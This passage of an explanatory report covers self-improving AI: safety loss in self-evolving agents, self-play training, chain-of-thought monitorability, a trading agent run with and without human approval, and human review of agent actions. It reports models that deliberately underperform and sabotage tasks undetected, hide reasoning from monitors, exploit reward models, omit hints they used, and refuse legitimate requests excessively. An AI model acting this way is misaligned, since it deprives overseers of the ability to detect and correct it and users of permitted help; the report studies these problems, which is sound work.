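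Deleting the original record may not work either. An agent often turns several past tasks into a skill, a reusable set of instructions or code that it stores separately. Pu and colleagues describe a study called SkillJack, in which researchers contaminated an agent's experience and found that the resulting skills could survive deletion of the records they came from. Some of the study's measures, such as whether the agent selects the harmful skill, are indirect and don't always show that harm would follow.

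*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the safety problem to this step from experience to skill. A note about one past task becomes a procedure that the agent applies elsewhere, perhaps with access to more sensitive data. In the medical records example, the tool was adequate for the customer database it was built for but became unsafe when the agent used it more widely.

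To remove a harmful lesson, engineers therefore need to know which skills, notes and later versions came from it. Erasing the whole memory is simpler, but it erases everything useful the agent has learned. Agents aren't yet good at forgetting selectively. Pu and colleagues cite a benchmark, Bemula, in which the memory systems tested either left the unwanted information recoverable or deleted too much.

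### What repairs restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change. For weights, they gave the evolved model a short round of safety training. For memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently. For the workflow, they added a safety instruction to the step that selects an answer. The last column of the table shows what share of the lost safety each repair recovered.

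| Repair | Measure | Original | After learning | After repair | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory reminder | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory reminder | Unsafe choices with hand-written memories | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow instruction | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

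Safety training recovered the largest share, but it had only 4.5 points to recover, a difference of 18 answers on a test of 400. It also takes extra computing, and a system that keeps learning would need it repeatedly. The added instructions take almost no time, but most of the loss remained. These figures measure only safety, so they don't show whether the repaired agents became worse at their work. An agent that relies less on its memories may also benefit less from the good ones.

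When agents were instructed to assess the safety of outside software first, their refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0% with one model and from 2.70% to 68.5% with another. Every project in that test contained malicious code, so an agent that refused most projects indiscriminately would also have scored well. A test on clean projects would show how much useful software such an agent turns away. For tools that agents build themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning for vulnerabilities before storing a tool and checking it again at each reuse, but they didn't test this.

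More caution can make an agent measurably less useful. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which memories of past refusals led a web agent based on GPT-4o to take fewer unsafe actions but refuse more legitimate requests. If a repair cut unsafe actions from 20 to 10 per 1,000 requests but added 50 unnecessary refusals, users would lose five legitimate requests for each unsafe action it prevented. That might be worthwhile for an agent that handles bank transfers but not for one that edits holiday photos.

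One way to limit this loss of usefulness is to set a minimum standard. ReSI, another method in the survey by Pu and colleagues, produces several candidate models and considers only those that still comply with harmless requests and follow instructions well enough compared with the initial model. It then keeps the candidate with the largest safety gain. Because the comparison is always with the initial model, a series of small losses can't take usefulness below the minimum. Tests covered four models, but only one to three accepted rounds each, so it's unclear whether the gains would last over hundreds of changes.

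Other repairs act on stored skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests a method for agents that write their own skills. When an agent reuses a skill, part of the method attributes what happens to particular skills and retires those that prove unsafe. Checking at reuse can catch a skill that was safe for its original purpose but is unsafe in its new use. However, it adds work to every reuse, whereas a check before storage happens only once.

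Shao and colleagues also recommend human review of any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety rules, and human approval for critical actions, such as writing files and calling other programs. A coding agent does these things constantly, so applying the approval rule strictly would stop it at almost every step and remove most of the speed that autonomy provides. Reviewing changes to goals would take much less time, but it wouldn't have caught the service agent, whose instructions never changed. A person would have needed to review what counted as success for that agent, or look at what it was storing in its memory.

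## Training without human examples: AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Human guidance can hold a system back as well as protect it. A system that learns by copying people picks up their mistakes and habits, and its training may give it little incentive to find anything better. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. Its neural networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves, and then improved through self-play, in which a program plays against itself. The next year, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo.

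### Learning Go from the rules

AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights, so its first games are random too. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe this improvement loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually finds a better move than the network alone would.
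2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

After every 1,000 training steps, the loop tests the new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and adopts it only if it wins more than 55% of them. A network only as good as the current best would pass about one time in 50. In a three-day run with 4.9 million games of self-play, 700 such tests would add 280,000 games, or about 6%. The tests also run in parallel with training, so strict checking slows it very little here.

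After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days. The table gives Elo ratings, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
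| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result overstates the harm done by human examples, because the network's design had changed as well. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same games, two of the changes added about 600 Elo points each. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but began with human games and relied on hand-designed features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11.

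Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only on expert games. The copy played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. The copy remained better at predicting human moves. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later played new ones more often. It learned "ladders" only much later in training, although human beginners learn them early.

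This worked because the rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game without error and with almost no computation, and the program can raise its score only by winning. Its opponent also improves at the same rate, so it never runs out of suitable practice.

People still had to supply those rules in a form that a program could apply. The usual human scoring rules aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so the researchers used Tromp-Taylor scoring for training. To save time, the program resigned games that looked lost, but the researchers had it play 10% of games to the end so that they could keep wrongful resignations below 5%.

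*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Earlier chess programs had needed a lot of tuning by people.

### Rewarding correct answers

A language model can also learn from a reliable judge. Many models now write a chain of thought, working through a problem in text before answering. Developers used to teach this by showing models solutions written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such solutions can limit a model because people often leave out steps like checking and reconsidering. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the results in January 2025, and *Nature* published the study that September.

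DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples of reasoning. It used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded a correct final answer and the required format, and ignored the quality of the reasoning. Training then compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

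If four of the 16 attempts are correct and all follow the format, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had taught it to reconsider its work. The training took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, and Guo and colleagues estimate that it cost $202,000.

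AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, but R1-Zero started from a base model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of this text came from web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that a model with this background can improve its reasoning without further human demonstrations.

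### What readable reasoning costs

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward did not penalize either problem. Guo and colleagues made two changes to address them in their next model, R1.

Guo and colleagues first collected R1-Zero's reasoning on thousands of problems and kept the readable attempts with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of it in a more natural style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. R1's training began with these examples, so people contributed mainly to how it presented its reasoning. The researchers did this mostly to make the model pleasant to use, and they warn that humanlike reasoning may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

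The second repair was a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language. It is added to the other rewards, including a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A chain with 10% of its words in another language loses 0.1, so that much mixing increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

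Guo and colleagues measured the effect of this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, while performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. Making the output more legible therefore reduced performance slightly, though this result comes from a single small model.

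The loss of accuracy from requiring one language may depend on when developers impose the rule. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models were significantly more accurate on a mathematics benchmark when they could mix English and Chinese than when they had to use one language. That experiment restricted the models while they answered, after training had led them to mix languages. DeepSeek applied its reward during training, so its model could adapt.

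R1's scores at different stages show the combined effect of all the changes.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After training with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
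| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The readable examples made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline in mathematics to the small number of examples. Further training restored the AIME score, but the olympiad and science scores never returned to R1-Zero's level. We can't tell from the table how much of that loss is due to readability. Training R1 took 46,000 GPU hours, on top of the 101,000 for R1-Zero.

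### A model that writes its own problems

R1-Zero still needed people to write its questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed that need in *Absolute Zero* with the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the system described earlier that trains on coding problems it sets itself. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model is given part of this and has to work out the rest, for example by predicting the output or finding an input that produces it. Ordinary software checks both the problem and the answer by running the Python code.

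The model receives a reward for setting useful problems as well as for solving them. A problem that it always or never solves earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in six of eight earns 0.25. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards for problems that the model only occasionally solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A model that sets its own problems needs some such rule, because it could otherwise practise easy ones forever. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) makes that requirement its central claim.

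Although every practice problem was about code, average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and 15.2 for another. Specialised code models trained by reinforcement learning had gained only 0.65 points on average. The system beat comparable models by 1.8 points across mathematics and coding, even though those models had trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. Larger models gained more.

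Zhao and colleagues also noticed occasional chains of thought that worried them when they used Llama 3.1 8B. They call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such training needs more attention to safety. The researchers could detect the problem because they could read the model's reasoning. The software that checked the answers couldn't, because it only tested whether the code gave the right result. Shao and colleagues found that other models trained this way gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests.

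### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Readability therefore matters for safety as well as for convenience. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can look for signs of intended misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, but that developers could easily lose this opportunity. They call on developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect these signs.

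OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model is better at controlling what it writes there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Forkast reports that the model's score for controlling its chain of thought rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

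In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described this lack of control as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that one model at that time succeeded in controlling its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when the chains were 10,000 characters long. That figure may not be comparable with Astra's, because scores vary greatly with reasoning length.

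OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

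Part of the pressure comes from efficiency. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same network layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A standard would help because a company that acts alone in keeping reasoning readable may fall behind competitors that don't.

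OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Better base models and some architectures can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The study also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, whereas the March research found that training on checkable answers reduced this control. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between capability and monitorability in small models, so the effect seems to depend on the model and its training.

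Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought that is informative about the model's output. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes confining dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model, and suggests that a few percentage points of extra cost would make up for the capability that similar designs lose. Neither paper is evidence that developers could restore Astra's monitorability as cheaply.

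Reasoning can be readable and still may not be accurate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. R1 mentioned the hints it used only 39% of the time, despite the work on its readability. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a newer Astra model missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. A plausible explanation may have misled it, although OpenAI hasn't explained the result or said how many cases were compared. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

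### Goals that a program can check

Human examples most clearly hold back progress when a program can check the result. When only people can judge success, removing them is riskier because the system has to learn from an imperfect substitute for their judgment.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek didn't use a reward model to score R1-Zero's reasoning because they had found that models exploit reward models during long training. For R1's helpfulness, which has no answer key, they trained a reward model to predict which responses were better. When they trained on its scores for too long, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. For tasks such as writing, they relied on examples that people had helped to produce.

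Yet those 400 steps also show that the division is not strict. R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 in the final stage, even though the helpfulness judge had been trained on 66,000 pairs of responses in which another DeepSeek model, not a person, chose the better one. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, so the two judges might just favor the same kinds of responses. But human voters on the website Chatbot Arena also ranked R1 joint first in January 2025, after an adjustment for style. An imperfect judge can thus guide real improvement for a while. AlphaGo Zero could train against the rules of Go for 40 days, but DeepSeek had to stop using its helpfulness judge much sooner.

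Researchers are still looking for ways around this limit. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, where there is no single correct answer. If human evaluations keep showing improvement from such methods, the division will matter less. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes fully self-driven improvement of language models as an open problem, because many language tasks lack a reliable automatic check.

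People can also make a goal checkable by a program when it wasn't before. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training because it was difficult to determine if they were correct, but a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. For 7,655 programming problems without public tests, DeepSeek's researchers built a way to check solutions instead of demonstrating them. They had a model generate tests, then used correct and incorrect submissions to select the good tests.

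The language-consistency reward is only a partial success of this kind, because it counts the words in the intended language but doesn't measure whether a reader could follow the argument. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that badly specified rewards can make reasoning harder to monitor.

A perfect check can also be too narrow. Winning is nearly all people want from a Go program, so the rules of Go cover nearly the whole goal. People want more from a language model than correct answers. They also want it to give reasoning they can follow and to refuse dangerous requests, a tendency that the agents in the previous section lost.

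## A trading agent run with and without human approval

A program can measure a trading agent's profit, but profit over a few weeks depends largely on luck, so it can't show overnight whether a change to the agent's trading rules was good. Either a person judges the change before the results are in, or the agent goes ahead without that judgement. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that has worked both ways. For two and a half weeks a person had to approve every revision to its rules, and then for five weeks the revisions from its nightly review took effect automatically. Zhang and co-author Meng Li know of no earlier published account of a deployed language-model trading agent run both ways.

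AllPath has run since August 2026 on a paper-trading account, which uses live market prices but no real money. A second account mirrors the operator's real holdings, and the operator places any approved orders for it by hand. The operator is Tian Zhang, the paper's first author, so the same person approved the revisions and assessed the results.

### What the agent may change, and what checks it

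Each trading strategy is a text file with a thesis, which explains why to hold a stock, and rules, such as selling everything if the price falls below $170. While the market is open, ordinary code checks the rules against current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. The file also records whether the code should monitor the strategy and which trades need the operator's approval.

After the market closes, a language model, Claude Opus 5, reviews the day and may propose a revision. The checks come in this order:

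1. The review has limits of its own. It gets 12 rounds of tool use by default, and its tools can only look things up, update the agent's notes or propose a revision. It can't place an order or approve anything.
2. Code checks that the proposal is a readable file for an existing strategy, has a higher version number, and changes only the thesis and rules. The agent therefore can't give itself permission to trade without approval.
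3. Under the human-gated regime, the operator reads the agent's reasons and a comparison of the old and new text, then approves or rejects the revision.
4. Code repeats its checks and confirms that nobody has changed the strategy file since the agent wrote the proposal.
5. When a rule later triggers a trade, code limits the size of the order and the number of trades per day. Some orders then wait for the operator as well.

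In the autonomous regime, the nightly review skipped the third step. A circuit breaker would have restored that step if the account had fallen too far below its peak value, but the account never fell that far.

None of the code checks considers whether a revision is a good idea.

### One revision, from proposal to decision

The agent's first revision concerned Nvidia shares. The strategy was supposed to buy more shares when the price fell, and to stop once they made up a set percentage of the portfolio. One rule gave that limit as 12, meaning 12%, but the code measured positions in decimals, so the limit should have been 0.12. The code treated 12 as 1,200% of the portfolio, so the limit had no effect.

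On 11 August, the nightly review detected the mismatch and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2. It also proposed deleting a rule for buying after a price rise, because a purchase that day had raised the average cost of the holding by 2.4%. The proposal passed the code checks and joined the queue. The operator approved it unchanged, and the new version took effect.

In this case, human approval only delayed the repair. The agent had found a serious fault that the code checks couldn't detect, because the faulty file was in the correct format. Without human approval, the same repair would have taken effect within about two minutes.

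Later in August, the review proposed buying Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC near the market price after their shares had risen. It argued that this was different from chasing a rising price, but the Nvidia proposal came close to the practice that the first revision had removed. Both proposals passed the code checks, but the operator, Zhang, rejected them. Zhang believes that chip stocks move in cycles and wanted to wait for prices to fall.

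### Two and a half weeks with approval, five without

The operator could also ask for revisions in a chat with the agent. These revisions needed human approval throughout, including in the second period.

| | Nightly review, human-gated | Nightly review, autonomous | Chat, human-gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 11–27 August | 27 August – 2 October | 27 August – 2 October |
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
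| Took effect | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | – | 1 |
| Replaced by a newer draft | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Time to decision | Median 8.8 hours | About 2 minutes or less | Not reported |

In the first period, the operator rejected two of the six proposals from the nightly review. With so few proposals, the underlying rejection rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The low rejection rate in the chat is a poor comparison, since many of those proposals probably came from conversations in which the operator had already said what to change.

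The 56 automatic revisions don't suggest a steady drift towards more risk. Of the changes to the agent's selling prices, four moved a stop-loss closer to the market price and five moved one further away. But Zhang, the operator, disagreed with much of what the agent added, and later removed 11 of its 19 new rules, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one day, so the removals reflect at most eight separate decisions. As Zhang points out, a removal doesn't prove the rule was wrong.

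Some of the worst faults had nothing to do with revisions. For several days, all four live strategies were marked as drafts, which left their stop-losses inactive, but every screen showed the strategies as normal. In the autonomous period, the broker's system sent a reply without an order number, and AllPath recorded the order as submitted. This used up five single-use rules on trades that never took place. Approving each revision wouldn't have prevented either fault. The operator found both by hand, because finding them required someone to compare what the system reported with what it was doing.

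### Information or delay

The operator could only approve or reject a revision, so each approved revision was the same one that would have taken effect without human approval. The operator could therefore improve the result only through the two rejections.

Waiting for approval of revisions took up little trading time. The agent proposes them after the market closes, so a decision before the next opening uses no trading time. The longest wait, 80.7 hours, spanned a weekend and took up about one trading day. Delays matter more for orders, because prices move in the meantime. In one case recorded in the agent's notes, a rule to sell shares in the chip maker Micron triggered above $1,050, but the price was $1,038, 1.1% lower, by the time the approved order went through.

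Without approval, a rule that the operator didn't want typically stayed in force for eight days. Waiting overnight is short by comparison, so requiring human approval seems reasonable for these revisions. Reviewing the proposals would also have been light work, since the two channels together produced about three a day in the second period.

The rejections added information, since the proposals didn't include Zhang's view of the chip market. But Zhang could have supplied that view once by writing it into the theses of the chip strategies, where the agent would have read it before every later proposal. It is also unclear whether the view was right, because Zhang reports no returns and doesn't say how the rejected purchases would have turned out. Zhang wrote down the reason for the rejections from memory on 12 September, more than two weeks after the second rejection.

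The two regimes ran under different conditions. The models stayed the same, but the market rose in August and behaved differently in September. The agent changed as its notes and strategies accumulated, and Zhang fixed faults in the code along the way. The nightly review of the paper account also went from one proposal every three days to almost one a day.

Running two copies from the same starting strategies, one with human approval and one without, would have removed most of these differences. Even then, the results might not show which approach was more profitable. If the gap between the copies' daily returns varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the gap in their total returns after 25 trading days would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, enough to hide a modest benefit from approval.

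Zhang claims only that certain things happened, not that either regime is safer. That caution is appropriate because the study covers one system, and its only reviewer is also an author. Even the main finding, that a person rejected revisions that had passed every code check, follows largely from the design, because the checks looked only at form. The setting also favoured human review, since there were few proposals and the reviewer was an expert who cared about the outcome, although no money was at risk in the paper account.

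### Checks that test the content

Automatic gates can do more than AllPath's. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), the Kicker Research Team tested changes to a personal assistant's instructions by running the assistant on simulated emails, some of which were designed to extract private information. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempted updates, 12 because of risk and 8 because the assistant became less useful. On one model, adopting the changes directly would have raised violations in 140 attacks from 21 to 39 or 55. The researchers deliberately chose risky changes, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about ordinary updates.

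Human guidance still did well in that study. On another model, the system repaired a faulty update and reduced violations from 9 in 84 attacks to none. A general rule about the owner's authority, which the researchers wrote by hand, achieved the same result.

Agents are less reliable when they write their own guidance without such testing. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents with and without skills, the reusable instructions described earlier. Human-curated skills raised the agents' scores by 18 to 25 percentage points, while skills the agents had written themselves lowered them by 8 to 12 points. In October, *Skill∞* (2026) reported that a system that repeatedly improves its skills scored 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills. In finance, the human-curated skills were still ahead by 37.8% to 26.7%, though on only nine tasks.

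People can also explain what is wrong instead of only approving or rejecting. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that diagnoses its own bad answers and proposes repairs. Experts corrected its diagnoses and wrote down their reasons, and the researchers used these to revise its rules and prompts. Its agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases. But every change to the system's documentation needs a person's approval, and none had received it when the paper appeared, so a strict approval requirement can hold up an improvement loop completely.

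### Approval by habit

Human approval is much less useful if the reviewer stops paying attention. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 developers who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public software projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each developer's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, requests for corrections halved, and the developers wrote fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues suspect habit, but they didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents may have improved.

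Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, a coding agent that asks permission before running commands. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with one for an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

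An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that a tester caught, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. These results favour a feature that Anthropic sells, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, so the results don't show how much it would interrupt legitimate work.

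People do better when they make fewer decisions about things they understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds on a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. Its figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, and an automatic reviewer blocked 54%. People who set standing rules in advance blocked only about 40%. They mostly chose the rule "ask" and then approved the actions when asked.

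How readily people approve an agent's requests also depends on the kind of decision. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some of its actions without looking closely. A revision to a trading strategy is more like a plan than a command, which may be one reason AllPath's operator hadn't slipped into approving everything.

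Pressure to produce more can weaken review even before habit sets in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that the share of code changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68% at a company that told its developers to double their output. But review need not weaken. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that unreviewed changes by AI agents became less common in public projects. The typical wait before such a change was accepted also grew, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026.

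Zhang's remedy for AllPath's hidden faults was clearer screens, but these may not be enough to improve judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), eight experts had to examine the evidence and choose a direction for each revision before they saw the system's proposal. A reviewer who has already committed to an answer can't simply accept the agent's argument. AllPath's approval screen instead shows the agent's reasons alongside the change.

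## AI research by people and AI together, or by AI alone

AllPath's operator could only accept or reject what the agent proposed. People can also do the research with AI as a partner, which Weston and Foerster (2025) call co-improvement in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. Writing from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, they urge developers to build AI that does research with people, from choosing a problem to analysing the results. They claim that this would lead to superintelligence faster and more safely than building AI that improves itself alone.

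### Faster, and safer

Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI should make faster progress together because they currently excel at different things and AI isn't yet mature enough to do all of the research alone. They point to past breakthroughs that combined new data with a new method, such as training the neural network AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. People found these combinations only after many dead ends, and AI could help them search. Weston and Foerster also want benchmarks and training data for research collaboration, because AI became much better at coding once developers worked on that skill.

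They argue that joint research is safer because people who take part in every step can see where the research is going and change its direction. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" in a way that ignores what people need. Joint research could also produce new safety methods. For example, an AI with superhuman skill at theoretical work might help people prove that a system is safe.

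Weston and Foerster report no experiment. Their historical examples show that research is slow, but no autonomous AI was competing with the people who did it, so the examples aren't evidence that people and AI together are faster than AI alone. The speed argument may also stop holding, because Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more skills. Once waiting for a person takes more time than the person's contribution saves, developers will have to choose between speed and human guidance. The safety argument holds for longer, but only while people understand the research they are steering.

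Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to lead eventually to a superintelligence that can improve itself, with people guiding each step on the way. Foerster earlier helped to create The AI Scientist, a 2024 system for fully automated research. The two now contrast such systems with their own aim of producing better research rather than simply more papers.

### Clune's case for going ahead

Jeff Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, defends the more autonomous route. He also worked on The AI Scientist, and recently co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence. He gives three reasons for his choice:

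- Superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks.
- Somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should help to build it.
- Self-improving methods can make AI safer. Clune has worked on programs that search automatically for a model's surprising abilities and failures, which developers can then fix.

The second reason weakens the first, because if self-improving AI is inevitable, most of its benefits will come whether or not Clune works on it. His decision would then mainly affect how soon the technology arrives and how safe it is. His case therefore depends on whether his company's safety work does more good than its contribution to the race does harm, and he doesn't estimate either.

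Conitzer's game of two developers can be used to answer the claim of inevitability, because it shows that "somebody else will do it" is a poor argument for starting when the danger is great. In the version with the flammable house, where a second RSI process adds no risk, a developer might as well start if the other is certain to. But suppose the other developer starts only with probability p. With Conitzer's payoffs, starting is worth 1 − r and holding back is worth −pr, where r is the expected damage. Starting is better only if p is greater than 1 − 1/r. For an r of 1.5, the developer has to be more than 33% sure that the other will start, and for an r of 10, more than 90% sure.

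Conitzer suggests that developers may expect each other to continue because they always did when AI was less dangerous. A new company devoted to self-improvement probably strengthens that expectation. But his model leaves out Clune's third reason, because r is the same whoever starts. A careful developer might be right to join in if it lowered r for everybody, but that would require the others to adopt its safety methods.

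It is also hard to say what "safe enough to start" would mean. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for proceeding with RSI. Suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining very different outcomes.

### Agents that repair other models

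Experiments have begun to test whether AI can do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures. These are ways a model departs from what people want, such as deceiving users, flattering them or hacking rewards. The researchers worked at Anthropic or with its fellows programme.

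For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each attempt went through these steps:

1. The agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then chose a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
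3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, and disqualified it if the model had clearly become worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

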